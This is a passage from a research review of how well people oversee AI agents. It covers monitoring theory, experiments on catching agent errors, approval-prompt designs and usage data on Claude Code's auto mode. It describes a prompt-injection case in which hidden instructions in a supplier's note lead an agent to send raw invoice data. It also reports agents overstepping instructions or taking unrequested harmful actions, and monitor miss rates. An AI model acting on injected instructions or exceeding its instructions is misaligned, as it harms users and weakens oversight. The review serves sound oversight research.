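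The railway signallers had worked with their route-setting software for years, so they knew which situations it handled badly. Laboratory staff have less time to learn this about a language model. The two best models that Chandra and colleagues tested came out in September 2026, a month before the results. A user has to check about 150 runs completely, and find no errors, to be 95% confident that an agent errs in fewer than 2% of its runs. At one run per working day, that takes seven months, and the laboratory may have switched models by then.

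Performance also varies with the task and the settings. Chandra and colleagues tested five agents with and without web access. GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without access but only 21 with it, largely because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. Opus 5.5 solved one problem without access but produced no valid answer to it with access. Each agent attempted the full set only once per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance, and a scientist's impression from ten problems would be even less reliable.

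A changeable tool could conceivably improve monitoring, as software of varying reliability did in the 1992 flight simulation. Users may also learn which mistakes to expect without knowing how often they occur. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about a "sense of familiarity" with what the agent gets wrong and what it almost always gets right. Users may lose that familiarity when the model changes. A laboratory could keep using one version for a year so that staff can learn how it tends to behave, but it would have to go without any better versions released during that year.

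### A monitor on duty

Sheridan and Hennessy treat monitoring as part of running a process, and it is part of a control-room crew's job on each shift. But the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely watched their agents work, and most never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it ran. They talked mostly about reviewing finished code. When they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts. These are the developers' own descriptions. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks that needed little watching.

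The person who checks an agent's work is usually also the one who wants the result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that people not oversee output they would benefit from approving. A scientist whose plot supports her hypothesis has a reason to stop looking for mistakes. The researchers argue from incentives and do not measure how scientists behave. The same scientist may also be the best person to check the plot, because she knows what it is for.

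Checking afterwards has advantages. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She also called people without time pressure "impressive problem solvers". A scientist who opens a finished analysis the next morning may therefore be a better monitor than one who watched it run for three hours, unless the agent has done something irreversible, such as deleting the raw data. Developers also supervise before the agent starts, by forbidding certain actions or agreeing on a plan. This fits the planning and instructing steps of supervisory control, even though the monitoring step fits poorly.

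### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge was also concerned about how automation affects its monitors over time. A designer automates a plant because operators are unreliable, but leaves them the tasks the designer can't automate. The operators get less practice, yet they have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Better automation makes practice rarer, so the most successful systems may need the most investment in training.

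Manual skill fades when people seldom use it, and knowledge becomes harder to recall. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Theoretical physics may soon face a similar problem. Chandra and colleagues write that some of their problems would until recently have suited new researchers, but that people should now assign them only as exercises. If students skip such work, fewer of them will later be able to tell when an agent has used the wrong formula.

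*Ironies of Automation* draws on earlier studies and industry experience, and does not measure how many errors operators catch. The capsule experiment weakly supports its claims about manual skill and does not support those about diagnosis, but a few hours in a simulator can't show the effects of using an aid for ten years.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues apply these ironies to AI agents and summarise the result as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who rely on an agent do less of the searching, doubting and comparing that builds judgement. Approving its requests tires them, and they start taking shortcuts, such as treating fluent wording as a sign of accuracy. Developers may then count those approvals as successes and use them to train the next model. This training would favour confident, easily skimmed summaries,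 which would weaken scrutiny further.

Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people using AI rather than overseeing it. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence of whether someone can find an error in an agent's analysis. Other evidence consists of users' own accounts of struggling to pay attention. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

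Using an agent and overseeing it could have opposite effects. Someone who accepts an agent's code unread gets no practice, while someone who looks for faults in it every day may get better at finding them. Researchers could test this by following three groups for six months: people who do the work by hand, people who accept an agent's output unread, and people who review it carefully. All three groups would then search for the same planted errors. If the careful reviewers found fewer than the people who had worked by hand, that would directly support the claim about overseeing.

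Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether users catch them. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. But a laboratory may want its staff to trust the agent less if they trusted it too much before, and seeing the aid fail made the students in the capsule study less inclined to skip checks.

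### Adaptation, better tools and alignment

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a long plan. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt, and cite research in which improving models' reasoning made them invent more false information about their tools.

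Language models do differ from search engines, but this shows only that adapting to them is harder. The developers interviewed had already begun to adapt by dividing work into small, testable pieces. They had also picked up riskier habits, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful record of what it did. The reply also leaves out a benefit of rapid change, which is that a new model may make fewer errors even though its users know it less well.

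Better explanations, logs and displays might help people keep up. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they argue that using an explanation requires the same judgement that heavy use of AI weakens, and that the explanation can itself be wrong. They add that no interface can fully make up for the fatigue of a long session of approvals. Their argument is persuasive for explanations but less so for tools that need no judgement, such as a program that compares the files an agent used with those in the folder. They also recommend automated checks, and a one-second check is worth running however tired the user is.

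Another objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, will make close oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that the objection relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that models trained on users' preferences will learn from the approvals of inattentive users. The second point is a good one, but it applies less to training on results that a computer can verify, such as mathematical proofs.

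An agent can also share its user's aims and still make mistakes, so alignment alone would not end the need for checking. But the objection doesn't depend on agents being perfect. If errors become rarer and the stakes stay the same, less checking is needed, perhaps much less.

### High automation with high control

On the ten-level scale, more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats the two as separate dimensions and argues that good design can provide plenty of both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically but shows the image before the user takes the picture. If it focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can correct this by touching the person on the screen. Shneiderman also imagines a hospital pain pump that chooses safe doses using sensors and machine learning, while the patient squeezes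 a trigger to ask for more because the sensors can't measure how much it hurts.

A workflow agent could offer similar control by listing every file it excluded, with a reason and a button to restore the file. Another agent might give the same information in a 7,000-word log. If Shneiderman is right about design, people should catch more errors with the list, but the level of automation would not predict this difference because both agents would be at level 7.

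His examples illustrate designs but do not measure how many errors users catch. He calls for objective measures of control and autonomy, and acknowledges that lost skills and fading vigilance remain difficult questions. The camera also has advantages that an agent often lacks, since its mistakes appear on the screen immediately and the user knows whom she wants to photograph.

A monitor who can stop an agent also needs to know when to stop it. Passi and Singh argue that overseers need to know what a system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, be able to direct it, and intervene in time. They trace the difficulty to a "goal-plan-execution gap", meaning that an agent can go wrong when it turns a request into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions. In *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem*, Passi argues that effective oversight of agents is currently infeasible, partly because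 of this gap. The fruit-fly case counts against a strict reading of that claim, because the biology team did find the shortcut. But the team's project was meant to examine how agents worked, and few laboratories could give every analysis that much attention.

The team's work also shows that keeping control over an agent can have drawbacks. To decide whether a fly's leg was moving, an agent could apply a simple speed threshold, which Ryo could see as a line on a graph. A trained classifier could use more information, but it wouldn't give him that line. Bainbridge accepted a similar tradeoff in 1983, arguing that if people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods they can follow, even when others would be more efficient. The team also debated how much of the method to write into an agent's instructions. Detailed instructions leave less room for a shortcut like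 the one with the single fly, but writing them is a large part of the scientific work, and a scientist who has to spell out every step has less reason to use an agent.

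## Experiments on catching errors made by language-model tools

### A copilot and an agent on the same type of task

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) is the first controlled comparison of a copilot with an agent. Twenty students who used GitHub Copilot every week spent 40 minutes programming with it and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent that edits files and runs code by itself. Each student did the same type of task with both tools: analysing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing program, or fixing a bug in one. They completed 25% of the tasks correctly with the copilot and 60% with the agent (*p* = 0.02).

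Chen and colleagues graded the final code but did not count how many of a tool's mistakes the students noticed, so the study gives no catch rate. The study's only evidence on understanding is the students' own ratings. In these, 55% felt that they understood the copilot's output better than the agent's, but the overall preference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

Final correctness depends on both the tool's ability and the user's checking. If a tool gets a share *q* of tasks right at the first attempt, and the user finds and repairs a share *r* of the rest, the share that ends up right is *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*. The agent's 60% could have come from getting half of the tasks right and the students repairing 20% of its failures. If the copilot got 6.25% right, the same repair rate would produce its 25%. If it got none right, the students repaired 25% of its failures, a higher rate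 than with the agent. The results are therefore consistent with students checking the agent better than, as well as, or worse than the copilot.

When using the copilot, the students always ran the code themselves, but they tended to ask the agent to run it and explain what it had changed. Some still noticed surprises, including one who asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Another found the copilot's mistakes useful: "it's the bad code and errors that helps me understand". That comment fits the idea that doing part of the work keeps people familiar with it. However, none of the students had used a coding agent before, and practice might have reduced the difference between the tools.

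Students who reached a correct solution spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time with the copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent. The agent figure combines time spent reading its output with time spent writing the next instruction, so it does not show how much of the difference came from less checking.

### Approving plans and approving steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) kept the agent the same and varied how much people took part. It gave 248 crowdworkers an agent built on GPT-3.5 that handled six everyday requests in a simulation, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. About half could edit the agent's plan before it started, and the rest had to accept it. Independently of this, about half had to approve or change each action, while the agent acted automatically for the rest.

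In a study by He and colleagues, the researchers chose three requests for which the language model had itself made errors in its plan and three for which its plan was sound. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Participants who could not edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed ones and about 13% of the sound ones, so on average they showed no sign of being able to tell them apart.

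However, a flawed plan could still lead to the right result. The plan for paying a credit card bill received a middling grade, but the fully automatic agent paid the bill correctly 78% of the time, so someone who trusted that plan was usually right.

The currency request is a cleaner test. It called for two transactions, but the plan put both in one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always left out one transaction unless somebody split the step. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, but only 11% of those with a fully automatic agent distrusted the plan, as did 20% of those who would later approve each action. Once the agent had carried out the plan, 48% of the first group and 44% of the second distrusted the result. A missing transaction may be easier to notice among completed actions than to foresee from a tidy plan.

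The last two figures also compare automatic execution (level 7 or above) with step-by-step approval (level 5) on the same error. People who approved each action were no more likely to distrust the result than people whose agent acted automatically, contrary to what the framework implies. Distrust is a rough measure, because people can distrust a result without having found anything wrong. About a tenth of participants with the fully automatic agent distrusted its flight bookings, nearly all of which were correct.

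Approval did help people repair some errors. For the trip to Japan, the agent had a sound plan but usually picked an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Step-by-step approval raised the share of correct outcomes from 6% to 23% among participants who had to accept the plan, and from 3% to 22% among those who could edit it. In both groups, approval corrected just under a fifth of the runs that would otherwise have failed.

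Editing the plans was less useful. It raised the share of correct outcomes for the currency request from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it also damaged correct plans. When the agent then acted automatically, the alarm request succeeded 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% of the time when participants had been able to edit it. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. A laboratory that counted edits as evidence of good oversight would also be counting harmful edits.

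The participants were crowdworkers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model. A scientist who depends on the outcome might check more carefully. Sound plans could also suffer less damage when people know the task well.

### How often an agent should ask

Confirming every step an agent takes is tedious, but confirming only at the end can mean repeating the whole job. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat when to confirm as a scheduling problem. They watched eight people supervise agents and found a common routine. The person checks whether the current state is right. If it isn't, the person traces back to the first error and corrects it, and the agent redoes everything from there.

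Let *V*(*i*) be the shortest expected time needed to finish once the user has confirmed every step up to *i*. If the next check comes at step *j*, the model adds up the possible costs and chooses the *j* that makes the total smallest:

*V*(*i*) = min over *j* of [*c* + *P* · *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*ₘ(*D*ₘ + *R*ₘ + *V*(*m* − 1))].

Here *c* is the time the check takes, and *P* is the probability that all steps from *i* + 1 to *j* are right. The sum covers each step *m* where the first error could occur. *Q*ₘ is the probability that the first error is at step *m*, *D*ₘ is the time needed to find it, and *R*ₘ is the time needed to correct it and redo the work up to *j*. The calculation starts at the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards. Earlier checks are more worthwhile when steps are less reliable or take longer to redo.

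The researchers tested the schedule on 48 people from a university, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Six of each person's seven trials contained a planted error copied from a real agent's failure, such as not replacing an item that was out of stock. Participants took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with one check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

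These results cover time but not the share of errors that participants found. Time is an ambiguous substitute because someone who overlooks an error also spends no time repairing it. The model also assumes that a check always reveals whether the state is right. This is equivalent to setting *d*, the chance that a check finds an error, to 1 in the earlier calculation of how much monitoring is enough. If people often approve a wrong state, the agent builds on it, and the best schedule may be different.

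Each intermediate check took 38% less time than a check at the end, because there were fewer steps to consider. Reviewing fewer steps at once could also help people notice errors, and 81% of participants believed that intermediate checks reduced errors. But participants sometimes misjudged where checks were needed. Many thought shopping was too trivial to need frequent checks, although the shopping agent had the least reliable steps of the three agents, each with an 87.5% chance of being correct. At that rate, only about a third of eight-step runs would be free of errors.

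### Reviewing a finished run

Reviewers missed nearly half of the wrong answers in the last of three studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were already somewhat familiar with agents. All three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code while recording its actions in text and screenshots.

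In the first study, participants ran several jobs at once and the errors arose naturally. One job was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In another job, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart, and one participant believed it, but the cart held two.

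Noticing a problem did not always lead to action. One participant saw that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. Counting only the errors people act on would miss cases like this, but including every error they notice would overstate how well they oversee the agent.

The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished run. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each format had its own questions, which may account for some of the difference. The checklist also took the longest to review. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this easy to believe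 because it shows the steps but not how the agent carried them out.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record, with links from each requirement to the supporting text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers from GPT-5 runs, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
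|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught 54% of the errors with either display. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, but only because participants stopped rejecting correct answers. They also became more confident in their mistakes. With the new display, they were more confident about the errors they missed (4.8) than about the ones they caught (4.2).

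Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green tick beside each completed requirement added to this false confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so the display showed one even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

With only 24 wrong answers per display, the experiment could have missed a real difference of ten or even twenty percentage points. The 54% may also be higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers asked directly whether each answer was correct and many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life.

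### What an approval prompt shows

An approval prompt usually describes only the next action, but that action may be wrong because of something that happened several steps earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

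The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's rules.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original rule and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
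| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

All four prompts are at level 5, but the catch rate ranged from 45% to 76%. A general increase in refusals explains little of this difference, because refusals of safe requests rose by only about six percentage points.

Most of the improvement came from giving people facts they had lacked. This differs somewhat from making checking easier, because people could not have found the raw invoice rows in the shortest prompt however hard they looked. The last two rows of the table give a more direct test of effort. Both prompts contained the same facts, but the final one connected them, for example by stating that the attachment came from raw rows and that the agent was about to send it. After statistical adjustment, the final prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but this benefit is uncertain because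 the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. There was no benefit for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people refused 23 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which would be very unusual in a laboratory. If 1% were unsafe and people refused requests at the same rates, then with the best of the four prompts they would stop seven or eight of the 10 unsafe actions in every 1,000 requests and refuse about 140 safe ones. After that many false alarms, users would probably start to approve requests more readily and catch fewer of the unsafe ones.

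Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that supplies the combined statement. It flagged 107 of 120 violations (89%), a higher rate than people achieved, though on a different set of cases. With one agent, blocking everything that the software flagged or could not assess reduced the number of runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 out of 120, but it also reduced the number of legitimate jobs completed from 104 to 100. For rules that software can check, an automatic block may therefore be more effective than a better prompt. People who read the software's statements would still depend on its accuracy, and the experiment did not test whether they would notice a wrong statement.

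### Experts who receive wrong advice

Much of the evidence on how experts respond to wrong advice comes from doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers to medical questions both with and without a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help, but there was a danger in cases where the physician was right and the model was wrong.

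In those cases, physicians kept their correct answer 92% of the time when the model's advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. Citations also made them more willing to accept good advice, raising the share of wrong answers they corrected from 34% to 77%.

The physicians judged whether a source supported the advice, so the comparison was not randomized. Wrong answers with supporting sources may have been more plausible, and physicians already persuaded by the answer may have read its sources more generously. Even so, citations look like a risky aid to checking, because they are meant to speed up verification but can also lead people to stop too soon. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

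The timing of advice may matter too. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians working on hormone disorders rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one when the agent erred. They were more easily misled when its output came early and they had little help interpreting it. Someone who has already reached a diagnosis can compare the advice with it. A scientist could get the same benefit by writing down what a plot should look like before opening the agent's version, which takes much less time than repeating the analysis.

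Randomised trials have mostly measured whether AI improves doctors' overall performance, with mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. In one trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that doctors performed better with AI whether it gave the first opinion or the second. These averages combine the effects of good advice that doctors accepted and bad advice that they failed to reject, so a catch rate can't be calculated from them. A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues isolated the effect of bad advice by making the AI's recommendations systematically biased. Clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

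Wrong advice does not always do much damage. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with an AI tool for pathology rather than a language model, found clear automation bias in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors worse. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to check whether court filings met the legal requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They also accepted some that unassisted reviewers would have avoided, but they gained more from following its correct advice than they lost through these errors.

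The advantage can disappear on questions that are difficult for the model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 items because the AI had low confidence in its answers. The AI had answered 76 of them incorrectly. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. Showing people two possible answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the model had got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on items it had got wrong. A laboratory that sends only an agent's doubtful results to a scientist might do better to withhold the agent's answer until the scientist has formed a view.

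These studies show that experts can abandon correct judgements when given wrong advice, and that how often they do so depends on how the advice reaches them. To measure how much expertise protects them, researchers would need to give the same advice to novices.

### Level of automation or cost of checking

The table shows how the experiments relate to the level of automation and the effort of checking, the two predictors of missed errors. It omits experiments that mainly compared having AI advice with not having it, because they test neither predictor.

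| Study | What varied | Errors caught | Level of automation | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Copilot or agent | Not measured | No test | No test |
| He and colleagues, currency request | Automatic action or approval of each step | 48% and 44% distrusted the wrong result | Weak evidence against | No test |
| Zhou and colleagues | Checks during the run or only at the end | Time measured instead | No test | No test |
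| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Display of a finished run | 54% with both | No test | Weak evidence against |
| Hossain and colleagues | Contents of the approval prompt | 45% to 76% | No test | Some evidence for |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | Whether a citation seemed to support the advice | 92% without, 35% with | No test | Evidence against, if a citation makes checking cheaper |

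Catch rates differed widely even when the level of automation stayed the same, so level alone predicts them poorly. The effort of checking does not explain all of these differences either. The new display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more, and citations apparently made physicians worse at resisting wrong advice. A quick check helps only if it is likely to expose the error, and a tool that makes checking easier (lowering *k* in the earlier inequality) can also make a check less likely to work (lowering *d*).

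No experiment in the table varied both predictors to separate their effects. In the currency request, the level changed while the error stayed the same, but this was a single task with a crude measure of detection. In the approval prompts, the evidence changed while the level stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues measured checking times in advance, in a pilot with ten people, but did not use them to predict which errors people would miss. *Designing for Oversight*, a study by Narayanan and Feigh cited in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), concerns two related variables, namely how dependent people are on AI and how far the information they see is abstracted from the details.

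The comparison between a copilot and an agent remains the largest gap, because Chen and colleagues changed the tool's ability, the number of steps and the visibility of the work all at once. None of these experiments made the comparison proposed earlier, between a hard-to-check literature summary and an agent's easy-to-check file renaming.

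## Records and observation of agents in everyday use

Records of everyday use cover far more work than experiments do, but nobody knows how many errors that work contained. The records show how often people approved, refused or interrupted an agent, so they can reveal a change in monitoring but not whether people caught more of the agent's mistakes.

### More automatic approval and more interruption

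Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with agents that customers built on its models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but they could see only single tool calls from customers' agents, such as running a program or sending a message. They took a random sample of 998,481 of these calls. Privacy rules kept them from reading the material, so Claude sorted it into categories.

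At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops, and half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

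On the ten-level scale, someone who switches to automatic approval moves from level 5 to level 7 or above, which implies less control, whereas more frequent interruption suggests more. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users would then resemble the operator of the undersea manipulator, who could stop the arm at any moment. A single level can't express this change of strategy because it specifies whether the agent waits for permission but not whether anyone is watching.

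However, the two trends come from separate curves, which do not show whether the interruptions happened in sessions with automatic approval. Suppose that all sessions had the same number of turns and that experience changed only how often people turned approval prompts off. For the overall interruption rate to rise from 5% to 9% as the share of automatic sessions rose from 20% to 40%, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the rest (0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 and 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9). Such a large gap seems unlikely, so people's habits or tasks probably changed as well. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder work, which needs more human input.

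The most experienced users were unusually heavy users and may have behaved differently from the start. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. New users can also stop a bad command by refusing it at the prompt, while experienced users would have to interrupt. Total interventions may therefore have risen less than interruptions did.

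A fall in interventions is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

People were involved in 87% of the sampled tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% of those for complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the difference fits the idea that people check less when checking takes more effort.

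### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from an earlier figure of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Refusals fell from 7% to 3%, either because users were paying less attention or because the agent was proposing fewer bad commands.

An approval rate reveals neither attention nor error. Let *u* be the share of requests that are bad, *d* the share of bad requests that people refuse, and *f* the share of good requests that they refuse. The refusal rate is then

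*u* · *d* + (1 − *u*) · *f*.

A refusal rate of 3% could mean that 3% of requests were bad and people refused exactly those. It could also mean that 10% were bad and people refused three in ten of them, or that almost none were bad and people refused 3% of the harmless ones.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, 13 times the rate for single actions, although both kinds of request are at level 5. Anthropic plausibly concludes that people scrutinise plans more closely. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a different one, so some rejections will have reflected a preference rather than a mistake.

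To find out how well people read the prompts, the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts, although the level of automation was the same throughout.

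These catch rates are far below the 45% to 76% that Hossain and colleagues found with their approval prompts. Half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to ordinary use. The people, prompts and dangers also differed, so the rarity of dangerous commands may explain only part of the gap. The testers' own files were not at risk, and a scientist might take more care with her own data.

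Anthropic used these results to argue for auto mode, which it had introduced in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a second model reviews actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. In Anthropic's separate test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the automatic check missed 17%.

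Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Auto mode's check looks for commands that destroy things, can't be undone or reach outside the user's own environment, so it isn't designed to block one that subtracts the wrong background from a spectrum.

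Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August, so the February figures on experience describe a setup that many new users no longer start with.

### Approving actions and reviewing code

People who review finished work can also start to approve it more often. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, with 11,429 reviews in total. The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the least and the most experienced tenths, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The typical submission did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports almost the same rise from the same numbers of reviewers and reviews, so it adds little independent support.

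*Habituation at the Gate* interprets the pattern as consistent with reviewers approving code reflexively as their workload grows. But reviewers may also have learned which submissions deserve trust, and they should comment less often if there are fewer faults. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to re-examine the approved code and count its faults.

People who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily watch how the agent produced it. Reading the code would not reveal, for example, that the agent had opened a file of passwords while writing it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference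 was not statistically significant.

Developers in the survey also reported how much autonomy they gave their agents in each of 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1%. If scientists are similar, knowing that a laboratory uses an agent for data analysis would be little help in predicting the level of automation at which any one person runs it.

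Developers who granted more autonomy did not compensate with more safeguards. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve some actions without close review (70% against 43%), and the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Warning laboratory staff about risks may therefore not make them read the prompts, although the association doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

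### Workflows with no approval step

Some workflows run without anyone present to approve their actions. People who may not be programmers build them on the platform n8n, using a visual editor to connect language models to email, databases and other services. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) analysed 6,003 public n8n templates that include a language model. They followed the model's output for up to six steps to see whether it reached an external action, such as sending a message or writing to a database, and what steps came before that action.

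| What happens to the model's output | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to an external action | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| Passes through workflow logic first | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Passes through human review first | 167 | 2.8% |
| Reaches no external action | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| Could not be traced | 372 | 6.2% |

Some workflow logic checks nothing, such as a step that sorts messages by topic, but one template for tracking invoices includes several checks. A language model extracts the amounts from scanned text, and ordinary code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. Ambiguous cases go to a person. But Tang and colleagues point out that these checks mainly target malformed, duplicate or inconsistent output, so a misread digit in an otherwise normal invoice could get through.

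Built-in error handling has a similar limit. About 30% of the templates included it, and in 11% Tang and colleagues could link it to the model's output. The most common settings retry a failed step or continue despite the failure, but a fluent wrong answer usually doesn't count as a failure, so it triggers neither.

Someone may still check the result when a workflow leads directly to an external action. For example, if the action is a message to the person who built the workflow, she may read it carefully when it arrives, which is monitoring at level 7.

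Template files also don't record whether anyone ran them or added an approval step first, and people publish many of them as examples or tutorials. The 2.8% is therefore not an estimate of how many working systems have human review. It does show that someone who copies a public template will seldom find a human checkpoint in it.

### How developers supervise coding agents

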